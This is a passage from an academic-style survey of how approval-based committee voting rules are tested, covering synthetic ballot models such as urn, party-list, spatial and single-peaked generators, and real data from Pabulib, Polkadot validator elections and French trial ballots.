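Under both models, voters approve candidates independently of one another once the central ballot is fixed. Xia's theorem from the previous section then applies, so if the central ballot contains exactly k candidates, AV, PAV and CC all elect them in almost every large election. If it contains more than k, chance determines which of them win, and if it contains fewer, chance determines who fills the remaining seats. For the same reason, a single center hardly ever creates a minority that AV leaves out. In the comparison of committee rules by Faliszewski and colleagues, AV satisfied JR in virtually all of the 1,000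 resampling elections.

Implementation details can also matter. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, a 2026 paper, uses a variant in which each candidate joins the central ballot independently with probability p, so the ballot's length varies. With ten candidates and p = 0.2, the central ballot is empty in 11 percent of elections, and the voters then have no common opinion to deviate from. The experiment also draws p and φ uniformly between 0 and 1, so voters approve half of the candidates on average across all its elections.

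### Herding: the Pólya–Eggenberger urn

In the urn model, blocs form because voters copy earlier voters. The urn initially holds one copy of each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a ranking, adopts it and returns it with α·m! further copies, where α is the contagion parameter. If α is 0, the model is IC. If α is 1/m!, each voter adds one copy, and the model is the impartial anonymous culture of the previous section.

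After i − 1 voters, the urn has grown to 1 + (i − 1)α times its original size. Voter i therefore draws one of the added copies with probability (i − 1)α/(1 + (i − 1)α). Szufa (2024), in *Map of Elections*, derives from this that the expected number of different ballots among n voters is at most

1 + 1/(1 + α) + 1/(1 + 2α) + … + 1/(1 + (n − 1)α).

With 100 voters, the limit is about 36 different ballots for α = 0.05, 16 for α = 0.2 and 5 for α = 1. When there are many candidates, two voters rarely draw the same ranking by coincidence, so the true figures are very close to these limits. Any two voters cast the same ballot with probability about α/(1 + α), which is 5, 17 and 50 percent for these values of α. The first few draws largely determine which ballots become popular, although no ranking has an advantage at the start.

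All of these values of α appear in published experiments, and so does 10/m!, whose effect depends strongly on m. With three candidates it equals 1.67, which produces strong herding. With ten candidates it is about 0.000003, so in 99 percent of elections with 100 voters nobody draws an added copy, and the experiment effectively uses IC. Keeping α fixed gives the same amount of herding at different values of m. Some experimenters draw α for each election from a gamma distribution with mean 0.8. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2025) disputes, for moderate values of α, the view in several earlier papers that urn elections are unrealistic.

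The truncated urn model turns these rankings into approval ballots by letting each voter approve the top p·m candidates, rounded up. If α is 0, every set of that size is equally likely, and if α is very large, almost everyone casts the same ballot. Voters in a bloc cast identical ballots, and the ballots of different blocs overlap only by chance. With 100 candidates and p = 0.1, two independently formed blocs share one approved candidate on average and none in a third of cases. The model can therefore represent opinion spreading by imitation, but not a candidate whom several blocs approve on merit.

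### Blocs with their own candidates: disjoint and party-list elections

The disjoint model combines blocs with individual variation. It has g central ballots with no candidates in common. Each voter picks one uniformly at random and then deviates from it as in the resampling model. Szufa and colleagues divide all the candidates among the g central ballots, whereas Faliszewski and colleagues put p·m candidates on each. The two definitions agree if g·p = 1, as in the experiment by Faliszewski and colleagues with 100 candidates, p = 0.1 and g = 10. With two blocs and the same m and p, each central ballot would contain about 50 candidates under the first definition and ten under the second. At φ = 0.5, the average voter would approve about 30 candidates under the first and ten under the second.

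In the ten-bloc version with φ = 0.5, a voter approves each candidate of their own bloc with probability 0.55 and each other candidate with probability 0.05. Since a tenth of voters belong to each bloc, every candidate has an overall approval probability of 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, the same as under p-IC with p = 0.1. Approval scores therefore cannot be used to tell whether the electorate has blocs. However, candidates from the same bloc appear together on ballots more often. Among voters who approve a given candidate, 32.5 percent approve any other particular candidate from the same bloc, compared with 10 percent under p-IC.

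In the comparison by Faliszewski and colleagues, with 100 voters and ten seats, AV satisfied JR in 63 percent of disjoint elections. That figure depends heavily on the setup. The ten blocs have ten voters each on average, which is exactly the group size, n/k, that JR requires. If φ is 0 and AV elects all ten candidates of one bloc, it violates JR whenever another bloc has ten or more voters, which happens in almost every election because bloc sizes vary by chance. As φ rises, some voters in the excluded blocs also approve a committee member, and fewer approve any particular candidate of their own bloc. The average share of voters who approve a given candidate outside the committee but nobody on it falls from 10 percent at φ = 0 to 9 percent at φ = 0.1 and 5.7 percent at φ = 0.5. The experiment spread φ evenly from 0 to 1, so the 63 percent averages over elections with sharply separated blocs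 and elections with hardly any. With thousands of voters, bloc sizes would be almost equal, and AV would satisfy JR for nearly every φ above 0. With five blocs, each would have about twice the required number of voters, and AV would violate JR for small φ regardless of the number of voters.

In a party-list election, any two voters approve either exactly the same candidates or no candidate in common. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats, and ten parties run ten candidates each. The parties have 19, 14, 13, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4 voters. Each candidate gets as many approvals as their party has voters, so AV elects all ten candidates of the largest party and leaves 81 voters without an approved member. The parties with 14, 13, 11 and 10 voters are all 1-cohesive groups, and leaving any one of them unrepresented violates JR.

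CC gives every party one seat. Under PAV, the first seat for a party with v voters adds v points, the second adds v/2, the third v/3 and so on. The ten largest gains are 19, 14, 13, 11, 10, 9.5, 9, 8, 7 and 7, so the two largest parties get two seats each, the next six get one each, and the two smallest get none. Both committees satisfy JR. If the largest party had 20 voters, it would be 2-cohesive, and CC would violate PJR by giving it only one seat.

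Apart from ties, AV can satisfy JR in such an election only if every party but the largest has at most nine voters. The nine smaller parties then have at most 81 voters together, so the largest must have at least 19. How often this happens depends on how party sizes are generated. Faliszewski and colleagues use an urn that initially holds one ballot for each of the g parties. Each voter draws a ballot, copies it as their own, and returns it with αg further copies. If α = 1/g, the voter adds one extra copy, and every assignment of sizes to the parties is equally likely. In the example above, α would then be 0.1, and AV would satisfy JR in about one election in 400. With a much larger α, a single party would more often have nearly all the voters, so AV would satisfy JR more often.

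In the experiment, AV satisfied JR in 8 percent of the party-list elections, but Boehmer and colleagues note in their survey that the paper does not report α. They also describe a method from a study of participatory budgeting, which divides 200 voters into groups of 5 to 20 and has each group approve 10 to 30 candidates. This keeps the groups comparable in size, so no party can dominate. Both experiments used "party-list elections", a term that does not specify how unequal the parties are.

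### Overlap, ballot length and similar candidates

The disjoint and party-list models exclude any candidate with support in several blocs, which creates the conditions under which AV fails. The p-IC and resampling models almost never create these conditions. In the nine-voter election, AV's committee {a, b, c} violates JR because of the three voters who approve only d. If those three also approved c, AV would elect the same committee, but all nine voters would approve c, and the committee would satisfy even EJR.

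A mixture model has several components, each with its own central ballot and parameters. Each voter picks a component and then draws a ballot from it. The components may have unequal weights, and their central ballots may overlap, so a candidate can appear in more than one. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues found that real budgeting elections usually need several components. Szufa uses a mixture of ranking models that draws some voters' ballots from a normalized Mallows model and the rest from the same model with the central ranking reversed, which creates two opposed camps.

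In a mixture of classic Mallows models, the separation between blocs again depends on the number of candidates, m. Two random central rankings are on average 22.5 swaps apart with ten candidates and 2,475 apart with 100. With φ = 0.5 in both cases, voters deviate from their own central ranking by about 7 and 97 swaps, respectively. Relative to this spread, the blocs are distinct but fairly close with ten candidates and extremely far apart with 100.

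Another limitation is that voters in most of these models approve similar numbers of candidates. In the party-list model with equal parties and in the truncated urn, every ballot has the same length. Under resampling with 100 candidates, p = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, ballot length has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so almost no voters approve just one candidate and none approve 40. Experimenters who truncate rankings sometimes draw a separate length for each voter, either uniformly from a range or from a rounded normal distribution. Boehmer and colleagues find the normal distribution the most appealing but know of no systematic study that shows which method is more realistic. Real ballots alone can't show this, because cities often limit how many projects a voter may approve in participatory budgeting.

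Boratyn and Stolicki (2026) argue in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* that none of the usual models for rankings makes voters regard candidates of the same party as similar. In IC, Mallows and the urn model, a party label would have no connection with a candidate's place on the ballots. The disjoint and party-list models do group candidates, but only for approval ballots, and the party-list model goes as far as making a party's candidates interchangeable.

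Boratyn and Stolicki build party versions of the ranking models, with 1,024 voters in each electoral district and k candidates per party. Their Mallows version starts from a ranking that lists the candidates party by party. Each district draws its own central ranking around this starting ranking, and its voters draw their ballots around the central ranking. Each step has its own dispersion parameter, so voters within a district can agree more than voters across the country. But all districts share the starting ranking, so voters everywhere tend to favor the party at its top. The model produces strong and weak parties, but not rival groups of loyal supporters.

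Their spatial version avoids this by giving each party a random position and scattering its candidates around it. Voters rank candidates by distance, so each party attracts the voters nearest to it. Boratyn and Stolicki compared each party's share of seats with its share of Borda points, which candidates earn from their positions in voters' rankings. In a small example with two parties, ten voters and three seats, one party has 57 percent of the Borda points and wins two seats, or 67 percent. Across the spatial simulations, a version of PAV in which voters approve their top k candidates was usually the most proportional rule. The k-Borda rule was usually the least proportional and favored large parties, as Bloc did to a lesser degree. They based these comparisons on spatial models rather than on Mallows because they consider spatial models closest to political elections.

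## Spatial models: voters and candidates as points

Spatial models like the one Boratyn and Stolicki prefer give every voter and candidate a position in a space. The axes usually represent political issues, such as taxation and immigration, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Two candidates with similar positions therefore share most of their supporters, which happens under p-IC only by chance. Experimenters usually measure straight-line distance and call these models Euclidean. Boehmer and colleagues found them in 20 percent of the papers with rankings and in 46 percent of those with approval ballots, more than any other synthetic model.

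The idea comes from economics. In 1929 Harold Hotelling studied two shops on a street whose customers go to the nearer one, and concluded that both shops would move to the middle. Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948 applies when candidates are ordered from left to right and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favorite then beats every other candidate in a majority vote, and the cycles that occur under impartial culture are impossible. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), treated political parties like Hotelling's shops, with parties choosing their positions to win votes. Later work, including James Enelow and Melvin Hinich's *The Spatial Theory of Voting* (1984), developed the theory for several issues at once. Simulations of committee elections place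 candidates at random instead of letting them choose positions to win votes.

### From points to ballots

For a ranking ballot, the program lists the candidates by their distance from the voter. A voter at 0.3 on a line, with candidates A at 0.1, B at 0.4 and C at 0.6, votes BAC. An approval ballot also needs a cutoff. In most experiments all voters have the same radius r and approve every candidate within that distance. If all points are uniform on a line of length 1, a voter approves a given candidate with probability 2r − r². In a square with side 1, the probability is πr² − (8/3)r³ + r⁴/2. The terms after the first correct for voters near an edge, part of whose range lies outside the space. With 100 candidates, the average number of approvals per ballot is:

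| Radius | Line | Square | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.32 | 54 | 24 | 9.3 |

The same radius gives ballots of very different sizes in different dimensions, so experimenters often use about 0.05 on a line and 0.2 in a square. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) uses radii of 0.025, 0.051 and 0.078 on a line and 0.134, 0.195 and 0.244 in a square, chosen to give average ballots of 5, 10 and 15 approvals. By contrast, *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) uses the same radii in one and two dimensions, from 0.04 to 0.32, with 50 candidates. If the axes have length 1, the smallest radius gives about four approvals per ballot on the line but leaves more than three quarters of the ballots empty in the square.

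Some experimenters let each voter approve the x nearest candidates instead, which makes all ballots equally long but gives some candidates an advantage that has nothing to do with voters' opinions. Suppose 100 candidates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and each voter approves the nearest ten. A voter in the middle approves everyone within 0.05. A voter at the left end has candidates on only one side and approves everyone up to 0.1. Candidates just below 0.1 are therefore approved by nearly all voters between 0 and 0.15, about 15 percent of a uniform electorate, compared with 10 percent for candidates in the middle. As a result, AV tends to elect candidates near 0.1 and 0.9. With a fixed radius of 0.05, no position attracts more than 10 percent on average. Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections*, saw similar concentrations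 of winners in the corners of a square and concluded that voters should not have to approve a fixed number of candidates.

They also tried drawing x separately for each voter, uniformly from 1 to 100. With 100 candidates, a voter then approves the candidate in position j of their ranking with probability (101 − j)/100. This probability falls by the same amount with each position, as Borda points do, so AV behaves like k-Borda on these ballots. Another method sets each voter's radius to a multiple of the distance to the nearest candidate, which avoids empty ballots.

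Candidates can also have radii. In the general model of Godziszewski and colleagues, every voter v has a radius r(v), every candidate c has a radius r(c), and v approves c if the distance between them is at most r(v) + r(c). They interpret r(v) as willingness to compromise and r(c) as charisma. On a line, if only voters have radii, the candidates each voter approves are consecutive. If only candidates have radii, each candidate's supporters are consecutive. If both have radii, neither property has to hold. For example, let a, c and d stand at 0, 0.5 and 1 with radius 0, and b at 0.5 with radius 0.6. Three voters at 0, 0.5 and 1 with radius 0.1 approve {a, b}, {b, c} and {b, d}, and a fourth voter at 0.5 with radius 0.6 approves all four candidates. Voter radii alone cannot produce these ballots, because b would have to be next to a, c and d, and a candidate on a line has at most two neighbors.

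Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, showed how much it can matter whether voters or candidates have radii. Individual representation is stronger than EJR because it requires every member of an ℓ-cohesive group, not just one, to approve at least ℓ committee members. For each committee size, they generated 500 elections per model with 100 voters and 50 candidates. Almost every election with candidate radii had a committee that provided individual representation. With voter radii, almost no election had one unless the committee had more than 35 seats. Nearly a fifth of the voters in the voter-radius model approved at least a fifth of the candidates. Such voters belong to many cohesive groups at once, and a committee cannot satisfy all of those groups.

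### The space and the points in it

Two dimensions are the most common choice, followed by one, though some experiments with rankings use up to 20. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, justify using two dimensions by pointing to the popularity of the Nolan Chart, a diagram that classifies political views by their support for personal and economic freedom. A plane is also easy to draw. A fast algorithm can find a winning CC committee when the points lie on a line, but Godziszewski and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard in the plane. This difference matters little in practice for elections of the usual size. Szufa and colleagues found PAV committees in under a second for elections with uniform points on a line or in a square, while their slowest p-IC election took 25 minutes on 13 processor cores.

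The shape of the space matters because candidates near an edge have fewer voters around them. On the line with r = 0.05, only a tenth of the candidates are close enough to an end to lose supporters this way. In the square with r = 0.2, 64 percent are within 0.2 of an edge. A candidate at a corner attracts 3.1 percent of the voters on average, compared with 12.6 percent for a candidate in the middle. If all points lie on a circle or a sphere, there are no edges, so no position has an advantage.

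Szufa and colleagues drew a map of elections that places those with similar approval scores close together. On this map, Euclidean elections are nearer to p-IC than to unanimous ballots, and the researchers call them rather chaotic. This is partly because, when points are distributed uniformly, candidates away from the edges have the same expected number of approvals. But the map uses only each candidate's total approvals, so it does not show that neighboring candidates share supporters.

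Clustered points represent an electorate with distinct camps. Elkind and colleagues used a uniform square, a uniform disc, a single bell-shaped cluster for a society with one dominant view, and four equal clusters, which could represent four parties. Godziszewski and colleagues put 70 percent of the points in a cluster around (−1, 0) and 30 percent around (1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 0.8, to test whether rules treat a large minority proportionally. In such electorates some candidates are systematically more popular than others, so AV favors the densest area however many voters there are, rather than following chance variations in where voters fall.

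Most experiments draw candidates from the same distribution as voters. Elkind and colleagues call this the representative candidacy assumption, and it lets them attribute any imbalance in the committee to the voting rule. The assumption excludes electorates where candidates differ from voters, for instance because only some kinds of people run for office. Godziszewski and colleagues modeled an extreme case with two overlapping squares. Voters are uniform on [−1.5, 3] × [−1.5, 3] and candidates on [−3, 1.5] × [−3, 1.5], so only 44 percent of the voters are in the candidates' square. A voter at (3, 3) is at least 2.1 from every candidate. This voter approves nobody if voters approve only candidates within a distance of 1, but helps elect the candidates closest to that corner if voters must approve the nearest ten.

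### Ten seats on a line

The one-dimensional setup of Faliszewski and colleagues has 100 voters and 100 candidates, all drawn uniformly from [0, 1], with a radius of 0.05 and ten seats. Every voter between x − 0.05 and x + 0.05 approves a candidate at x, and this interval covers a tenth of the line unless x is near an end. Winners at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95 would therefore give every voter an approved member. Random candidates are not at exactly these points, but neighbors are only about 0.01 apart. CC looks for the committee that leaves the fewest voters without an approved member, which by a rough calculation is an average of one or two of the 100.

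AV selects winners only by their approval totals. Away from the ends, approval scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, as they do under p-IC with p = 0.1. But two candidates who are 0.01 apart share nine tenths of their range, so their scores are strongly correlated. If 18 voters fall within one tenth of the line, a candidate at the center of that stretch has 18 approvals, the candidates on either side have nearly as many, and AV may elect several of them. Ten winners from a stretch of length 0.1, which contains ten candidates on average, cover at most a fifth of the line, and ten winners from two stretches of length 0.05 cover at most three tenths. Under p-IC, AV's winners have similar totals, but their supporters overlap only by chance, so about 80 percent of the voters approve at least one winner.

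A larger electorate does not prevent this. With 100,000 voters the scores are almost equal in percentage terms, but small differences in density still determine the winners, and neighboring candidates still benefit from the same differences.

The chosen radius also makes JR unusually hard for AV to satisfy with 100 voters. JR protects groups of ten, and a candidate away from the ends has ten supporters on average because the candidate's range, 2r, equals 1/k. The average group is therefore exactly the required size, as in the ten-bloc disjoint model. A candidate away from the ends has at least ten supporters with probability 55 percent, so a long stretch without winners is very likely to contain a group that JR protects. AV almost never satisfied JR in these simulations. With thousands of voters and a radius of 0.04, about 8 percent of voters would support each candidate, no group would reach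 10 percent, and any committee would satisfy JR. With a radius of 0.06, groups would reach 12 percent and AV would usually violate JR.

### Single-peaked rankings

Voters on a line always have single-peaked rankings, the kind Black's theorem requires. A ranking is single-peaked for a given left-to-right order of the candidates if, for every ℓ, the voter's top ℓ candidates are next to one another in that order. For the order A, B, C, the rankings ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA are single-peaked, but ACB and CAB are not. With m candidates, 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked for a given order, so with ten candidates, 512 of the 3.6 million possible rankings are single-peaked.

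Not all single-peaked rankings can come from points on a line. Suppose the candidates are ordered C, A, B, D and four voters rank them ABCD, ABDC, BADC and BACD. All four rankings are single-peaked, but *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives them as an example of rankings that points on a line cannot produce together. On a line, whether a voter prefers A to B depends on which side of the midpoint between A and B the voter is on, and the same applies to C and D. Two midpoints divide a line into three parts, so at most three of the four combinations can occur. Ten candidates at fixed positions have 45 midpoints, which allow at most 46 different rankings.

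Experimenters who want single-peaked ballots without choosing positions usually use one of two methods, both of which start from a random order of the candidates. Vincent Conitzer's method, associated with his paper *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2009), builds each ballot from the top. It picks the favorite uniformly at random, then repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether the nearest unused candidate on the left or on the right comes next, until one side runs out. Walsh's method, from *Generating Single Peaked Votes* (2015), builds each ballot from the bottom. A coin toss decides whether the leftmost or the rightmost candidate comes last, and the procedure repeats with the remaining candidates. This makes all 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings of the m candidates equally likely, so it is the single-peaked version of impartial culture.

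Walsh's method concentrates first places on the middle candidates, while Conitzer's spreads them evenly. With three candidates, the middle one is the favorite of half the voters under Walsh's method and of a third under Conitzer's. With ten candidates, each gets 10 percent of the first places under Conitzer's method. The two in the middle get 25 percent each under Walsh's, and the two at the ends get 0.2 percent each. Conitzer's method also creates two opposed groups, with a tenth of the voters ranking the ten candidates strictly from left to right and another tenth from right to left. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) accordingly describes Conitzer elections as more polarized and Walsh elections as closer to agreement.

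Walsh's and Conitzer's methods differ more when voters approve their top candidates. Suppose each voter approves their top ten of 100 candidates. Under Walsh's method, about 70 percent of the voters approve a candidate at the center. AV elects roughly the middle ten, and about 95 percent of the voters approve at least one of them. Under Conitzer's method, each candidate away from the ends is approved by 10 percent of the voters, and ten neighboring winners represent only about 19 percent. AV thus looks almost harmless under Walsh's method and very unrepresentative under Conitzer's, although both methods produce single-peaked preferences. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports that the winners of single-winner STV also cluster at the center under Walsh's method, but not under Conitzer's.

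Boehmer and colleagues recommend using both methods. They consider Walsh's the more natural version of impartial culture, while Conitzer's gives elections very similar to those from uniform points on a line. There is limited evidence on which is more realistic. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) deletes as few candidates or voters as possible from real elections to make them single-peaked, then examines where the voters' favorites stand in the resulting order. The results suggest that Walsh's method might be more realistic. However, the paper also describes the single-peaked elections it found as degenerate, so this is weak evidence about electorates that divide between left and right.

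### Evidence that voters behave spatially

The main evidence for spatial models comes from three-candidate elections. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared twelve models, including several variants of impartial culture. They used 883 elections from the Electoral Reform Society's ranked ballots, with 350 to 1,957 voters each, and derived 913 more from American surveys from 1970 to 2004 in which respondents rated politicians on a scale. The spatial model was the most accurate. The same researchers had earlier found a similar result when they compared six models on the survey data alone.

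Three candidates are a weak test of the dimension, though. Any three points in a plane that do not lie on one line allow all six rankings, so these elections cannot show whether a plane is enough for 20 or 100 candidates. Support from elections with more candidates comes from few datasets. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (Rolland, Aubin and colleagues, 2021) recommends the spatial model for ballots on which voters rate each candidate, based on a 2009 European election survey with 972 voters and eight candidates and an experiment during the 2017 French presidential election with 26,633 voters and five candidates.

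In *Political Space Representations with Approval Data* (2015), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Đura-Georg Granić used approval ballots from Germany to look for the smallest space that could represent the parties, and found that it needed at least four dimensions. Yet most of the spatial experiments with approval ballots that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed use only one or two. For realistic rankings, Boehmer and colleagues suggest Euclidean models with two or more dimensions, such as a five-dimensional cube.

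Adding dimensions improves the fit but makes the model harder to refute. In m − 1 dimensions, m candidates can all be equally far from one another, and a voter near the center of this arrangement can have any ranking, depending on their direction from the center. With at least that many dimensions, the model therefore fits every possible set of rankings. It meaningfully restricts voters' rankings only when the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of candidates.

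Distance also leaves out several influences on real votes. In a model with voter radii, two candidates with the same position get the same approvals, even if one is competent and the other is not. A model can represent quality by giving better candidates a larger radius, or by adding an axis for experience and placing all voters at the experienced end. The usual uniform cube does neither. It spreads both voters and candidates over every axis, and it weights the axes equally for every voter, so no voter cares about only one issue.

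Spatial models also omit name recognition. Under the radius model, voters approve every candidate within range, but few people would know all 100 candidates in a simulated election. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* resamples spatial ballots with φ = 0.1, using each voter's own ballot as the central one. If voters approve ten of 100 candidates on average, about one approval in ten is then unrelated to distance. This represents voters who sometimes miss a suitable candidate or approve an unsuitable one, but not the effect of a candidate's obscurity, which would reduce support among all nearby voters.

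Party loyalty can also break the link between distance and approval. A loyal voter may approve a party's whole list, including candidates far from the voter's own views, and reject a closer candidate from a rival party. Boratyn and Stolicki scatter each party's candidates around a common position, which makes the candidates similar but does not make voters loyal to the party.

Finally, a single point cannot describe someone with several separate tastes. Elkind and colleagues give the example of movies, where many people like different genres for different reasons. A voter on a line who approves candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 must also approve every candidate in between, unless candidates have radii of their own. Elkind and colleagues still consider spatial elections a useful test of rules for choosing movies, because they think a rule that performs badly on such simple preferences is unlikely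 to do better on more complicated ones.

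## Approval ballots from real elections

Each of these models assumes some process that produces the ballots. Real ballots need no such assumption, so experimenters use them both to check the models and as a substitute for simulated ballots. Few organizations elect committees by approval ballot and publish the votes, so most of the available data is adapted from votes held for other purposes, such as choosing city projects or trying out a new ballot at a presidential election.

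### City projects: Pabulib

Pabulib is a public library of participatory budgeting votes. Stolicki, Szufa and Talmon (2020), in *Pabulib*, introduced it with a standard file format that lists the budget, the cost of each project and every ballot. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, worked with more than 650 elections, most of them from Poland, where the law requires major cities to spend at least 0.5 percent of their budgets this way. By August 2025 the library had about 1,200 files, according to *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), some of them from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform rather than city residents. The 345 elections in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) have 5 to 220 projects and 200 to 40,000 voters.

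Ballot formats vary by city. In Warsaw, residents may approve up to 15 projects in their district and ten citywide. In Krakow they give three, two and one points to three different projects, and in Częstochowa they distribute ten points as they like. Wrocław and Zabrze allow one local and one citywide project. The format may also influence which projects people propose. Faliszewski, Flis and their colleagues compared project costs across cities and concluded that allowing only one choice discourages people from proposing small, cheap projects.

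The division into local and citywide contests also matters. In 2021 Warsaw voted on two projects for the same street, new plants in the citywide contest and a new pavement in the contest for the Białołęka district. The plants were cheaper and received 12,463 votes, 4,365 of them from Białołęka's own voters, against 1,932 for the pavement. But only the pavement won its contest. An experimenter can treat each contest as a separate election or pool them all, which gives different electorates from the same ballots. Where residents may vote only on local projects from their own district, pooling creates blocs of voters who approve nothing in common, whatever their opinions.

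### Validators: the Polkadot elections

Polkadot, a blockchain network, elects a committee of validators by approval ballot every day. Validators are the operators who add new records to the blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The network is secure as long as fewer than a third of the validators cheat. Anyone can stand as a candidate. Holders of Polkadot's tokens can each approve up to 16 candidates, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter holds. The sequential Phragmén rule then fills 297 seats. Voters earn rewards when their candidates win and do their job, but can lose tokens if a validator they support breaks the rules.

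In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (2023), Boehmer, Brill and colleagues collected 496 of these elections, held between July 2021 and May 2023. They describe this as the first collection of real committee elections with approval ballots. Each has 920 to 1,080 candidates and 18,202 to 48,025 voters. The average ballot shrank from about 9.7 names to 7.5 over the period.

On average, the 31 largest voters hold more tokens than all the others combined. Their average share is therefore at least 1.6 percent, or almost five seats' worth in a committee of 300, so one account can be a cohesive group by itself. Many large accounts belong to companies that run their own candidates and vote for them. Some owners enter up to 100 candidates and label them as copies.

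The researchers asked whether different rules would elect different validators, whether any rule would give some groups of voters too few seats, and whether any would give some groups too many, which would make the network easier to attack. They used 300 seats to keep the numbers simple and compared six rules. Four were AV, sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén, and the Method of Equal Shares, with sequential Phragmén filling any seats it left empty. The fifth, Satisfaction Approval Voting (SAV), divides each voter's weight equally among the candidates on their ballot and elects those with the highest totals. The sixth, Phragmms, was a possible replacement for Polkadot's current rule. It tracks how each voter's tokens are split among the elected candidates they approve. In each round it adds the candidate to whom it can assign the most tokens without leaving any earlier winner with fewer than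 that, and then evens out the split.

The rules chose very similar committees. No two rules ever disagreed on more than 51 of the 300 seats. AV's committees shared an average of 262 to 267 members with those of each other rule, and the committees of sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares shared 295.

Despite this overlap, the rules differed sharply on proportionality. To measure how far a committee was from satisfying an axiom, the researchers counted the losing candidates who broke it. A losing candidate breaks JR if the supporters who approve no committee member hold at least 1/300 of all tokens. For EJR+, the researchers also looked for larger groups of a candidate's supporters, with ℓ/300 of the tokens, in which every voter approves fewer than ℓ members. For priceability, they counted the losing candidates whose supporters could still afford a seat after paying for the winners. The table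 shows averages over all elections, with two measures of security in the last columns:

| Rule | Losers breaking JR | Losers breaking EJR+ | Losers breaking priceability | Tokens behind the weakest member | Tokens needed to replace a third of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 28.3 | 32.3 | 124.3 | 0.15% | 14% |
| SAV | 25.1 | 32.3 | 116.7 | 0.18% | 24% |
| Sequential PAV | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | 0.24% | not computed |
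| Sequential Phragmén | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 40% |
| Phragmms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 40% |
| Equal Shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27% | not computed |

AV violated JR in every election, and SAV violated it in all but 36. Under AV, a candidate needed approval from about 1.1 percent of all tokens to win, more than three times the 0.33 percent that entitles a group to a seat. Under sequential Phragmén, a candidate with 0.28 percent could win while one with 3.9 percent lost, because the loser's supporters already had enough other members on the committee.

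The last four rules in the table satisfied EJR+ in all 496 elections, although only Equal Shares guarantees it. Sequential PAV fails JR in the constructed ten-seat election but satisfied it in all of these 300-seat elections. However, its committees were not priceable in 169 of them. The four rules also exceeded their guarantees. Whenever a losing candidate's supporters held at least ten seats' worth of tokens, those supporters approved more than 13 committee members on average. AV gave the highest overall satisfaction, with voters approving 9.1 committee members on average, weighted by tokens. This average was 4 to 5 percent lower under the other rules.

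The security measures concern overrepresentation. For the fifth column, the researchers split each voter's tokens among the elected candidates that voter approves, so that the weakest member has as many tokens as possible. An even split would give every member 0.33 percent. The weakest member's backing matters because Polkadot takes away the tokens behind a member who cheats. Phragmms did better than sequential Phragmén in 209 of the 252 elections in which their committees differed, but never by more than 0.02 percentage points.

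The last column shows how many tokens an outsider would need to elect enough new candidates to replace a third of the committee, as a share of the tokens already in the election. Under AV, each ballot supports all 16 of its candidates with its full weight, so the same tokens can elect many attackers. Under sequential Phragmén and Phragmms, an attacker gains nothing by approving more than one candidate per ballot. Replacing a single member is hardest under AV, at 1.1 percent compared with 0.27 percent, but replacing four or more is easier under AV. The researchers consider an attack that needs 40 percent very unlikely, because it would take roughly all the tokens not used in the elections.

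Changing the committee size to 200 or 400 gave similar differences between the rules, but groups of voters were better represented on the larger committee. Letting a candidate win several seats had a larger effect than either change of size and reduced the variance in members' support by about 80 percent.

Every rule beat its guarantees, which may mean that the voters' preferences were easy to represent. However, the ballots did not resemble those of a party-list election, where the candidates that two overlapping ballots share make up half of the ballots' combined length. Here they made up about a tenth. The researchers conclude that most rules violate demanding axioms only in contrived elections. This fits the results for sequential PAV, but AV violated even JR every day.

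The 496 elections are far from independent and are more like repeated observations of one electorate over almost two years. On average, only 13 to 15 of the 300 winners changed from one election to the next, mostly because voters left their ballots unchanged. Most of the findings also held in 1,520 elections on Kusama, a related network with about 2,000 candidates and 10,000 voters per election, but Kusama uses the same system of staked tokens.

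### Presidential candidates and judges

The French data comes from volunteers who tried out other types of ballot during presidential elections. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 sets of ballots from on-site experiments by the Voter Autrement ("voting differently") project. Each set has 215 to 1,291 voters and 10 to 12 candidates. Unlike most of the other data, it concerns national politics, and the candidates had campaigned in public. But the experimental ballots had no effect on who became president, and an election for one president does not show how people would vote for a committee.

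The project did not collect approval ballots in every round. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) lists three cities, Louvigny, Saint-Étienne and Strasbourg, where voters in 2012 both approved and scored the candidates. Online participants in 2017 either rated candidates from 0 to 100 or ranked them, and those in 2022 either scored candidates from −1 to 2 or ranked their top four out of 12.

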